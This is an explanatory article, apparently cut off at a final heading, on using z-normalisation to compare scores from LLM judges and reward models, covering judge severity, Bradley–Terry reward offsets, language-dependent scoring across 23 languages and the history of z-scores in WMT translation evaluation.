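# Using z-normalisation to compare scores from different AI evaluators

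## Why scores from different evaluators lie on different scales

AI developers seldom have enough people to assess every response, so they use evaluators, which are systems that take an instruction and a response and return a score. One common kind is the judge, a general language model prompted to grade responses, usually with a whole number from 1 to 5. Another is the reward model, a language model trained on human or AI preferences to output one real number for each response. Developers use the scores to compare models on benchmarks, to filter out harmful or poor outputs, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards responses with high scores.

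A pointwise score is the number an evaluator gives to a single response without comparing it to another. Pointwise scores from different evaluators do not share a unit. One judge may give a 4 often and another rarely, and two reward models can score the same good answer 0.6 and 13.7. Anyone who wants to average scores from several evaluators, or check whether they all score Hindi differently from English, has to account for these differences first. The usual method is z-normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each score and divides the result by a standard deviation, both computed over a stated reference set of scores. How much of the difference this removes depends on why the scales differ.

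### One problem, three evaluators

The AI developer Skywork publishes an example with its reward models in which two responses answer a maths problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more, and splits what she has equally among herself and her two siblings. One response correctly gives each person 3 apples. The other leaves Jane out, divides 9 by 2, and ends with 4 apples each. Skywork also ran a judge on the same two responses, prompting it for an overall grade from 1 to 5.

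| Evaluator | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 70 billion parameters | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 13.69 | −9.19 | 22.88 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 0.56 | −8.50 | 9.06 |

The judge and both reward models scored the right answer highest, but their scores otherwise had little in common. The judge gave the wrong answer 4 out of 5, even though its written comments identified the mistake. The two reward models were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs but started from different base models. A cut-off at 5 would accept the right answer under the smaller reward model and reject it under the larger one.

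Judges and reward models score on different scales partly because they receive different inputs. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), a Cambridge study of eight evaluators in 23 languages, shows both input formats. The judge's range comes from its prompt, which tells it to be fair and to output an absolute quality score from 1 to 5, then presents the material to grade. The reward model receives only the conversation, with the instruction as the user's turn and the response as the assistant's, and no rubric or range. A final layer with a single output produces its score, so its range comes from its training.

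### How judges use a bounded scale

Judges can use the same 1 to 5 range differently. In the Cambridge study, four judges graded the same English responses to ordinary chat prompts, and their average scores were 4.42, 3.87, 3.40 and 3.18. The highest and lowest averages differ by 1.24 points.

Educational testing has a word for this, severity: a rater's tendency to score low or high whatever the quality of the work. A standard model of it appears in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits the model to human and machine ratings of summaries:

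$$\log \frac{P(\text{grade } c+1)}{P(\text{grade } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here θ is the quality of summary i, ρ is the severity of rater r, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on dimension d (such as fluency), and τ is the height of the step from grade c to the next. If one rater's ρ is 1 higher than another's, the more severe rater's odds of giving the higher grade at each step are lower by a factor of about 2.7, even if the two raters agree completely about which summaries are better.

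Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much AI judges differ in severity. Twelve judges scored the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their averages ran from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it, a range of 219 points, and eleven of the twelve were harsher than the reference. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, so the correlations show almost nothing of the 219-point range. On English essays, the judges' averages spread over 15 to 33% of the score range, whereas two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

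Not all judges are harsh. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five recent judges with human experts and found four of them too lenient. Severity also changes between versions of a model. In Sunkavalli's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A correction for one judge on one task may not hold for another task, or for the same judge after an update.

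Judges' scores differ in spread as well as in level. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that when two models are both told to use five grades, one may use all five and the other effectively only three. Judges also cluster their scores around different grades. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided the extremes and mostly gave middle grades, while *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a preference for the grade 4.

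Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that judges' scores crowd near the top of the scale. They gave twelve judges 5,000 prompts, each with a response that had won a comparison and one that had lost. On a scale of 1 to 10, some of the larger judges gave the losing responses an average score between 7 and 8. Judges also often gave both responses the same score. With five grades available, one 70-billion-parameter Llama judge scored the response that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and higher or equal in 92.6%, so it tied on about 42% of them. Another judge tied on 69%.

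Some of the difference in scale comes from the score range given in the prompt. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the judge, criteria and responses fixed, changed only the range, and converted all results to a 0–100 scale. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 when the judge graded from 0 to 5 and 89.9 when it graded from 0.74 to 1.48. The change was uneven across responses, since 28.8% moved by more than 10 points (13.8% in the paper's separate comparison of scale widths), while a uniform drop would have moved each by 7.5. Run-to-run variation may account for part of this, as Girrbach and colleagues found that even the steadiest judges repeated their most frequent grade only 70 to 80% of the time when sampled at random.

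### Why a reward model has no fixed zero

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x with two responses and marks the better one, and training has to turn many such marks into a scoring function r(x, y). The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking objects from paired comparisons. It sets the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ to

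$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%. To get the training loss, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of all the choices that annotators actually made and takes the negative logarithm:

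$$L = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{\text{won}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{lost}})\big)$$

Minimising L makes the observed choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression, with reward differences in place of the usual predictors.

Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters L. Suppose someone replaces r(x, y) by r(x, y) + f(x), where f is any function of the prompt at all. Then

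$$\big(r(x,y_1) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + f(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

and every probability, and so the loss, stays as it was. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the training method of that name, proves this for rankings of any number of responses. The probability of a ranking is a product of fractions, and the factor e^f(x) appears in the numerator and the denominator of each, so it cancels. A second lemma in the paper states that two such reward functions also lead to the same best model in reinforcement learning, under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. For the purpose that reward models mostly serve, then, the free constant does no harm, and developers have little reason to pin it down.

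*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a reward of 3 is not a probability that the response is correct, and that getting such a probability requires fitting a further calibration step. Even perfect knowledge of the preferences would not be enough to identify the true reward. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that a set of candidate reward functions can reproduce the true preference probabilities exactly without containing the true reward.

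Statisticians who use the Bradley–Terry model to score, say, chess players face a milder form of this problem. If a chain of games connects every pair of players, only one constant is free, and a convention fixes it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives these two conditions, a connected graph of comparisons and a linear constraint on the scores. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, because that gives the smallest total variance in the estimates. Preference data for reward models does not form a connected graph, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. The data therefore splits into a separate group for each prompt, each with its own free constant.

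A translated prompt counts as a different prompt, so a reward model's scores for it can be offset from its scores for the original. If annotators only compared Hindi conversations with Hindi ones and English with English, a reward model that added 3 points to every Hindi conversation but not to English ones would have the same loss as an otherwise identical model without that offset.

In practice, f(x) tends to be similar for similar prompts, because one network scores all prompts with the same weights. But its overall level is a by-product of the base model, the starting weights and the course of training. Some developers adjust this level during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists one method, reward centring, which subtracts a running mean. Other developers train partly on human ratings, which have a fixed range, so the argument above applies less strictly to their evaluators.

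### What sets the spread

Unlike shifting a reward model's scores, stretching them changes the Bradley–Terry loss. If all the scores double, the order of responses stays the same, but a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, and the implied probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred rises from 73% to 88%.

The standard loss favours a wider spread of scores when the labels are more consistent. If three annotators in four prefer one response to another, the loss is smallest when the two responses' scores differ by log 3, about 1.1. If nineteen in twenty prefer it, the best gap is log 19, about 2.9. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes this using a reward weight w and a temperature τ, which measures how random the choices are. The likelihood depends only on w/τ, so multiplying both by the same number changes no prediction, and the data cannot distinguish strong preferences with erratic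 choices from weak preferences with steady ones. The standard loss has no separate τ, so noise in the labels changes the size of the scores.

The choice of training pairs matters for the same reason, since pairs with an obvious difference in quality produce larger score gaps than pairs that people disagree about. If the labels never contradict each other, the loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. Something other than the preference data must then limit the gap, such as regularisation, which penalises large weights, or ending the training early. An added margin, which demands a minimum gap between winner and loser, has the opposite effect.

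The apple problem shows how far the sizes of score gaps can drift from anything annotators expressed. Read literally, the larger Skywork model's gap of 9.06 means odds of about 8,600 to 1 that people prefer the right answer. The smaller model's gap of 22.88 means odds of more than 8 billion to 1, although both models were trained on the same 80,000 comparisons. A single pair of answers can't establish each model's overall spread, but it does show that the two models' scores can't be read in the same unit.

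### The z-score

Let an evaluator give scores s₁, …, sₙ to the n responses in a reference set. Their mean m is the sum divided by n. Their standard deviation d measures how far scores typically lie from the mean:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - m)^2}, \qquad z_i = \frac{s_i - m}{d}$$

The z-score zᵢ is the distance of a score from the mean, in standard deviations. (Some software divides by n − 1 in place of n, which makes no practical difference with thousands of scores.) Take four invented responses, with scores from a judge and a reward model:

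| Response | Judge | Judge, z | Reward model | Reward model, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1.41 | −4 | −1.4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| D | 5 | 1.41 | 10 | 1.4 |

The judge's scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.71, while the reward model's have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 5, so the raw scores are on different scales. After z-normalisation, both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and A and D each have nearly the same score in both sets.

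The formula is a straight line in s, with slope 1/d and intercept −m/d. Because the slope is positive, a higher score always gets a higher z-score, and scores that were equal, like the judge's scores for B and C, stay equal. The ratios between gaps also stay the same, so a lopsided distribution remains lopsided, and a judge that used three grades has three z-values. Z-scores follow a bell curve only if the raw scores did. All of this holds for scores normalised with the same mean and standard deviation, but two scores normalised against different reference sets can switch order.

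Z-normalisation removes differences in severity and spread between evaluators. If one evaluator's scores have mean m and standard deviation d, and a second evaluator's scores are a times the first's plus b, with a positive, then the second set has mean am + b and standard deviation ad. Both a and b cancel when z is calculated, so the two sets of z-scores are identical. For reward models, this removes the arbitrary spread, but also any information the spread carried about how consistent the labels were.

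Evaluators can also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Sunkavalli's essay judges seemed to use too narrow a range, scoring weak essays 62 points too high on average and strong ones 216 points too low. Much of that may be regression to the mean, caused by sorting essays by an imprecise human score. A cleaner check with two human raters confirmed the narrowing on two of four English essay sets, but found none on another and the reverse on the last. Sunkavalli also tried corrections based on 100 essays with human scores. Matching the judge's mean to the human mean cut the typical error from 191 points to 160. Linear equating also matches the standard deviation, so it amounts to z-normalisation with the human scale as its target. It cut the error to 154 points, which the study could not reliably distinguish from 160. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays,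 which shifting or rescaling the scores cannot correct. Rescaling also cannot recover differences in quality when a judge gives nearly everything a 5.

Bradley–Terry training leaves a reward model's scores undetermined up to an additive constant f(x) for each prompt x. Z-normalisation subtracts only a single constant, the mean over the whole reference set, so any variation in f(x) between prompts or languages remains in the scores.

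### Comparing languages on the same content

The standard test of an evaluator, pairwise accuracy, cannot detect such constants. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda et al., 2024) describes this test for RewardBench, an English benchmark of nearly 3,000 triples, each with a prompt, a response that people preferred and one that they rejected. Pairwise accuracy is the share of triples in which the evaluator scores the preferred response higher. Both responses answer the same prompt, so f(x) cancels, as it does in the loss. All three Skywork evaluators count as correct on the apple problem.

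RewardBench divides its triples into four categories, called splits. Chat contains everyday requests, Chat-Hard contains cases with a tempting wrong answer, Safety covers when a model should refuse, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. Typical scores differ between splits, so the z-scores depend on whether the reference set is one split or all four.

To compare languages, researchers need parallel data, meaning the same instructions and responses translated into every language. Gureja and colleagues built such a set by translating RewardBench with Google Translate, having people check the translations, and removing items with serious errors. Zhou and colleagues, who use the same set, describe it as professionally translated by humans, which does not match Gureja and colleagues' description. With parallel data, a difference between an evaluator's Hindi and English averages cannot come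 from easier questions or better answers in one language, though it can still come from the translation. The z-score expresses that difference in units that do not depend on whether the evaluator grades from 1 to 5 or from −20 to 20.

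## The case for standardising within each evaluator and dataset

When one evaluator scores the same responses in 23 languages, its scores depend on how lenient it is in general, how good each response is, and whether it scores some languages higher than others. To be useful for comparing languages, z-normalisation must remove the general leniency and preserve the differences between languages. A few lines of algebra show that it does, under conditions that a researcher can check.

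### The parts of a score

Take one evaluator and one split, and let s with the subscripts ℓ and i be the score of item i (an instruction with its response) in language ℓ. Then

$$s_{\ell i} = m + \lambda_\ell + \beta_i + \gamma_{\ell i} + \varepsilon_{\ell i}$$

Here m is the evaluator's mean score on that split, over all languages and items. The language offset λ is the evaluator's mean in one language minus m. The item effect β is high for responses that score well in every language and low for those that score badly. The language-by-item interaction γ is the part of the score that depends on the particular combination of language and item, such as a joke that works in Spanish but not in Korean. The noise term ε is the variation from one run to the next. Because λ, β and γ are deviations from averages, the λs sum to zero over the languages, the βs over the items, and the γs within each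 language and within each item.

This way of splitting scores comes from generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on educational and psychological measurement. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies it to about 350,000 judgements of AI systems, with systems taking the place of languages. Anand ran every judgement three times because a single run can't separate the highest-order interaction from noise. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical copies from a cache, which would have made the noise look like zero.

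### Why the language difference survives

Let d be the standard deviation of the evaluator's scores on the split, again over all languages and items. With N items, the mean z-score in Hindi (H) is

$$\bar z_H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_{Hi} - m}{d} = \frac{\bar s_H - m}{d}$$

English (E) has the same formula with its own mean score, so the difference is

$$\bar z_H - \bar z_E = \frac{\bar s_H - m}{d} - \frac{\bar s_E - m}{d} = \frac{\bar s_H - \bar s_E}{d}$$

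The evaluator's level m cancels out, leaving the raw difference divided by d. This requires only that both languages use the same m and d.

To see what the raw difference contains, put in the parts of the score:

$$\bar s_H - \bar s_E = (\lambda_H - \lambda_E) + (\bar\varepsilon_H - \bar\varepsilon_E)$$

The item effects drop out because both languages contain the same items, and the interactions drop out because they sum to zero within each language. The noise shrinks as the number of items grows. If the Hindi items had been easier than the English ones, no choice of m or d could remove the difference between their average item effects from the equation.

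Anand describes the same cancellation for two AI systems that share items and judges. The items' difficulty and the judges' severity cancel out of the difference between the systems, and only the interactions with the system still make it less precise. Anand adds that this works for comparing systems with each other but not for comparing a score with a fixed outside standard, because the evaluator's severity does not cancel there. Likewise, a difference in z-scores can show that an evaluator scores Hindi above English, but not which of the two scores is right.

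Subtracting the mean does little in this proof, because the raw difference between Hindi and English contains no m. Subtraction is still useful for putting several evaluators on one chart, with zero as each one's average. Dividing by d makes differences comparable across evaluators, because it cancels any stretch in an evaluator's scale. Medical researchers do much the same when they combine trials that measured depression with different questionnaires.

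The method also needs no human scores. The correction Sunkavalli tried on essay judges used 100 human-marked essays. Repeating that for four splits in each of 23 languages would take 9,200 human marks, from people who between them read all 23 languages.

Sharing items also makes the comparison more precise. For the reward models in the Cambridge study of 23 languages, item effects accounted for an average of 81.2% of the variance left after subtracting each language's mean. The other 18.8% came from the interaction between item and language, plus any noise, though a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. If each language had its own 100 random items, the difference between two languages' means would have a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2/100), or about 0.14 standard deviations. With 100 shared items, only the 18.8% contributes, and the standard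 error falls to √(2 × 0.188/100), or about 0.06. Reaching that precision without shared items would take more than five times as many items per language.

### An example with two evaluators

In this example with invented numbers, a judge grades four items from 1 to 5 in English and Hindi, and a reward model scores the same items on a scale from about −25 to 5.

| Item | Judge, English | Judge, Hindi | Reward model, English | Reward model, Hindi |
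|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −25 | −17 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −15 | −12 |
| C | 4 | 4 | −5 | −4 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.5 | −11 | −7 |

Both evaluators score Hindi higher, the judge by 0.5 points and the reward model by 4 points. Averaging these raw differences gives 2.25, which has no particular unit, and 89% of it comes from the reward model.

The judge's eight scores have a mean of 3.25 and a standard deviation of 1.39. The reward model's have a mean of −9 and a standard deviation of 9.37. Dividing each raw difference by the evaluator's own standard deviation gives 0.36 for the judge and 0.43 for the reward model. Relative to the spread of their scores, both evaluators score Hindi higher by similar amounts, so they contribute about equally to the average of 0.39.

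The judge's grade of 2 for item A in Hindi is the mean of 3.25, plus 0.25 because the language is Hindi, minus 1.75 because A is a poor response, plus 0.25 for the combination of language and item. The last 0.25 arises because the judge gives Hindi higher grades on A and B but not on C and D. The z-score difference of 0.36 hides this pattern by averaging over it.

### Why each dataset needs its own mean and spread

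An evaluator's severity depends on what it grades. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study of how prompts affect judges, the choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores across all tasks combined, but 43.8% for summaries and 0.6% for translations. A single correction per judge would therefore not fit every task.

The Cambridge scores show the same pattern on a smaller scale. On English Chat responses, the gap between the most lenient judge, Aya Expanse, and the harshest, M-Prometheus, is 1.24 points. On Safety, the gap between these two judges is 0.51 points.

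Datasets also differ in how widely their scores spread, and comparing raw points makes a dataset or an evaluator look more precise when its scores are close together. Anand calculated the smallest difference between two AI systems that a single judge could reliably detect with thirty items. It was 1.24 points on items Anand had selected to distinguish systems and 0.63 points on MT-Bench, a common benchmark of open-ended questions. In raw points, the selected items look about half as precise. But the systems' averages spread over 2.63 points on the selected items and only 1.09 on MT-Bench. When divided by the standard deviation between systems on each set, the smallest detectable difference is 1.77 on the selected items and 2.67 on MT-Bench, so the selected items are more precise.

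Differences in how judges use the scale can also look like disagreement. Anand compared five open-weight judges and found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.92 times as much as judges from the same family. After Anand standardised how the judges used the scale, the ratio fell to 2.17. Judges from different families still disagreed more, but part of the original gap came from how they used the scale.

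### What the Cambridge study did

The study's four judges are Aya Expanse (32 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), Llama 3.1 (70 billion) and M-Prometheus (14 billion), which was built for grading in many languages. The four reward models, which have 7 to 27 billion parameters, are the Llama-based URM, the Qwen-based BTRM and two models from Skywork.

Each evaluator scored 100 items from each of the four splits in each of the 23 languages, for a total of 9,200 scores if none are missing. The researchers used the rejected response from each pair. Scores for rejected responses are more spread out than those for good responses, which are mostly near the top of the scale and leave little room for a language to score higher.

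The judges received grading instructions in the language of the item, so a judge's Hindi offset includes any effect of the Hindi instructions. Reward models receive no instructions, so their results are a useful check for this effect.

The researchers left the judges' grades in points because all four judges use the same scale from 1 to 5. They z-normalised the reward models' scores because the raw outputs are on different scales. They describe normalising within each model and split, which would make the z-scores average zero within a split, but the published z-scores do not.

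### Which languages scored higher

The table gives the averages over all four splits for ten of the 23 languages, ordered by the judges' scores.

| Language | Four judges, mean grade | Four reward models, mean z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| German | 3.25 | −0.13 |
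| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic score high with both kinds of evaluator, while English and the western European languages score low. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), an earlier workshop version of the study, reports shifts of up to 0.4 to 0.5 points for the judges, with Hindi, Greek and Hebrew the highest. Much of that range is due to Hindi. The judges' averages for the other 22 languages lie within 0.31 points of each other.

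When the judges' grades are averaged, the widest gap between languages is 0.51 points, between Hindi and Italian. The range for individual judges is 0.5 to 0.7 points, and the average falls at the low end because some of the judges' differences cancel out. English ranks last with the reward models, but the judges' average grades are lower for Czech, Spanish, Polish, French and Italian.

The researchers compared the reward models' average scores for each language with that language's share of text on the web, a rough guide to how much of the language the models saw in training. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was −0.58. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the languages, was −0.81. So languages with less text on the web tend to score higher, but not in proportion. English probably explains much of the difference between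 the two figures, because its share of the web is many times that of any other language, but its score is not nearly that much lower.

The study calls the high-scoring languages "lower-resource", but its own list puts 17 of the 23 languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Persian, in the high-resource class and the other six in the middle class. Indonesian is also a clear exception to the pattern, since it is in the middle class but has nearly the lowest average with the reward models. The study has no evidence on languages with very little text, such as most African languages.

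Every evaluator showed a language effect when tested on its own. Each test was an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between the language averages with the variation within each language. Its statistic, F, would be around 1 if language made no difference. F ranged from 2.31 for Aya Expanse to 29.10 for the smaller Skywork reward model, and chance alone would produce an F of 2.31 or higher less than once in a thousand times.

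Shifting or rescaling all of an evaluator's scores together does not change the F-statistic, so the evidence that each evaluator treats languages differently does not depend on z-normalisation with a single mean and standard deviation. Normalisation matters for averaging scores across reward models or comparing the sizes of their effects.

The test is also conservative for this design because it treats differences between items as random variation, even though every language has the same items. A test that matched items across languages would be more sensitive.

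The effect of language is statistically significant but explains little of the variance in scores. The F values imply a share of 0.6% for Aya Expanse, 6.5% for the smaller Skywork model, and between 1% and 2% for the other six evaluators. In a comparison of one random Hindi response with one random English response, quality will usually affect the scores far more than language. The offset matters when it adds up over thousands of responses, or when a response is close to a cut-off.

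### Two later judges

The study repeated the test on two splits with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which it calls frontier judges. Both models date from April 2025, and far stronger ones now exist.

| Judge | Split | Highest minus lowest language | Spearman correlation with resource level | Highest three | Lowest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | Hindi, Hebrew, Greek | English, Korean, Japanese |
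| GPT-4.1-mini | Chat-Hard | 0.55 | −0.71 | Hindi, Vietnamese, Hebrew | English, French, Japanese |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | Hindi, Persian, Hebrew | English, French, Italian |
| Qwen3-32B | Chat-Hard | 0.71 | −0.73 | Hebrew, Hindi, Greek | French, English, Italian |

The order of the languages is much the same as before, and Hindi and Hebrew are in the top three every time. The effect is not consistently smaller in the newer models. On Chat-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini's range of 0.55 points is slightly smaller than that of any of the original four judges, whose ranges run from 0.58 to 1.14. On Safety, Qwen3-32B's range of 1.28 is larger than any of theirs, even though the model reasons at length before it answers. Two models are too few to show a trend, and these results don't show how the strongest current models would score.

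### The same items in every language

The algebra relies on identical items, and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* shows how misleading results can be without them. In its translation task, language seemed to explain 32.5% of the variance in scores. But one dataset contained the output of real translation systems, which were better in some languages than in others. Without that dataset, the share fell to 3.0%. Nearly all of the apparent language effect had come from differences in translation quality, and z-normalising the scores would not have removed it.

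The Cambridge items are parallel only to the extent that their translations are accurate. Gureja and colleagues, who built the dataset, asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish which response in a translated pair was better. After the team had filtered the items and corrected some labels, the speakers agreed with the original preference in 94.2% of cases for Hindi, 95.3% for Indonesian and 98.0% for Spanish. The check did not cover the other 20 languages.

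It also tests preferences within pairs of responses, which is slightly different from what a comparison of pointwise scores needs. A clumsy translation can make both responses worse without changing which one is better, but both pointwise scores may change. Gureja and colleagues did not test whether human-written translations would change their results.

### Complete scores

Missing scores can undo the benefit of parallel data. In the invented example, if neither evaluator returns a score for item A in English, the English averages rise to 3.67 for the judge and −6.33 for the reward model, because A is the worst response. Both averages are now above the Hindi ones, so both evaluators seem to favour English. Z-normalising each evaluator's seven remaining scores does not change that, because the two averages stay in the same order. Dropping item A in Hindi as well fixes the problem.

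In the Cambridge study, all four reward models have the full 9,200 scores, and each judge is missing between 13 and 62. If 62 missing scores were spread evenly, each language would lose fewer than three of its 400, which could move its average by about a hundredth of a point. If they were all in one language, and the unscored responses deserved a grade one point below the rest, that language's average would move by about 0.16 points, a third of the largest gap in the study.

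*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) used z-normalisation on judges that did not all score the same answers. Twelve models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them, and graded each other's answers from 1 to 10. The ranking left out each model's grades for its own answers, which gives a harsh judge a small unfair advantage because it lowers every model's average except its own. If it grades 1.1 points below the others, each rival's average falls by 0.1 points, because the judge supplies one eleventh of that rival's grades. The judges differed in severity, and higher-ranked models tended to grade more harshly.

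Normalising each judge's grades kept the top five models in the same order and moved no model by more than two places. The Spearman correlation between the normalised and raw rankings was 0.979. On the 257 questions with complete scores, the ranking did not change.

Together, the two steps of z-normalisation left the order of the models unchanged on these questions, though either step could have changed it. Subtracting each judge's mean removes the advantage that a harsh judge gets from not grading itself, and dividing by each judge's standard deviation gives more weight to judges that use a narrow range of scores. When evaluators have similar spreads and score the same material, z-normalisation often produces the same ranking as the raw averages. It matters much more for reward models whose spreads differ several-fold.

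### One reference set for all languages

The proof used the same m and d for Hindi and English. If a researcher instead subtracts the Hindi mean from the Hindi scores and the English mean from the English scores, both languages average zero, and the difference between their averages disappears whatever scores the evaluator gave. Adding one extra column to a grouping command can be enough to cause this.

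The prompt has to stay fixed too. With a plain prompt, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* graded lower than the other judges, averaging 2.29 on question answering, but its grades fell within their range under the other prompting strategies. The same model with a different prompt therefore counts as a different evaluator when its mean is computed.

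Even with one shared reference set, a z-score of zero represents only the average of the languages in that set. If the Cambridge study had included five more languages that the reward models score as highly as Greek, the mean would have risen, lowering English's z-score even though its raw scores stayed the same. The difference between the English and Greek z-scores would have changed only through the change in the standard deviation.

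## The objection that evaluators must score the same material

If an evaluator has scored the same items in two languages, its general leniency cancels out of the difference between its scores for each language. Human annotators rarely score every item, because they don't have time. Machine translation researchers z-normalised annotators' scores for years anyway, and their experience shows how the method performs when evaluators score different material.

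### How translation researchers came to use z-scores

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which research groups submit translation systems and annotators judge the output. In 2006 the annotators graded translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and for fluency, and the organisers normalised the grades because annotators used the scale differently. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, report that annotators agreed less when grading translations than when ranking them against each other. In 2008 WMT dropped the grades and relied on ranking.

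Ranking had its own bias. Annotators ranked five translations of the same sentence, so a system lost more often if its translations kept appearing next to a professional's, and won more often if they appeared next to those of weak competitors. A ranking also did not show how close the best system came to a perfect translation.

Graham and colleagues had proposed an alternative in 2013, later called direct assessment, in which an annotator rates one translation at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. WMT tried it in 2016 and made it the main method in 2017. To cancel the difference between harsh and lenient annotators, the organisers z-normalised each annotator's scores, using that annotator's own scores as the reference set. They based the official ranking on each system's average z-score.

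The organisers added a safeguard, described in 2018. Annotators worked through tasks of 100 translations, and each task contained the same proportion of translations from every system, so a harsh annotator lowered every system's scores equally. The organisers also knew that annotators adjust their use of the scale to the quality of the translations they see, and the equal proportions spread that effect evenly across systems.

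### When annotators score different sentences

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, argued that z-scores lose their meaning without this safeguard. Suppose annotators X and Y score different sets of sentences. Each annotator's mean μ is the sum of a personal leniency v and the average quality q of the sentences in the set, so

$$\mu_X - \mu_Y = (v_X - v_Y) + (q_X - q_Y)$$

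We can calculate only the difference between the two annotators' means from their scores. If X's mean is higher, X may be more lenient or may have received better translations. Y could even be the more lenient of the two, if X's translations were much better. Z-normalisation gives both annotators a mean of zero, which removes the differences in leniency and quality together. If both score the same translated sentences, there is no difference in quality, so z-normalisation removes only the difference in leniency.

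Knowles illustrates this with three tasks of four sentences each. One sentence in each task has a raw score of 50.

| Raw scores in the task | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 50 | 20.4 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | 62.5 | 32.3 | −0.39 |

(These standard deviations divide by n − 1, as WMT's did, which matters with only four scores.) If the three tasks come from annotators of different severity, the z-scores are a fair correction. But the second task may contain one of the damaged translations that WMT mixed in to check annotators' attention, and the third may contain a professional's translation. In that case, the three sentences are equally good, and their z-scores differ only because of the other sentences in each task.

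### How WMT lost its safeguard

In 2018 two groups of researchers disputed a claim that machines had matched human translators. They found that the apparent tie disappeared when they took account of factors such as the surrounding text. WMT responded in 2019 by having annotators score a document's sentences in order, all translated by the same system. For each task, the organisers drew documents at random from all systems until they had about 70 sentences, then added the quality checks.

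A task of this size could not include every system, because there were ten or more systems and documents often ran to more than ten sentences. Knowles counted which systems shared tasks in the 2019 English–Lithuanian competition. MSRA-MASS-c and Online-A each appeared in 44 tasks, but the human translation was in 29 of MSRA-MASS-c's tasks and only 19 of Online-A's. The human translation's high scores raised the mean in those tasks and so lowered the other systems' z-scores, which affected MSRA-MASS-c more often than Online-A.

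The software used for part of the evaluation made this worse because it recorded which task each score came from but not which annotator gave it. The organisers therefore computed a separate mean and standard deviation for each task. An annotator who completed ten tasks was treated as ten annotators, each with a small and possibly unusual sample of systems.

### Knowles's simulations

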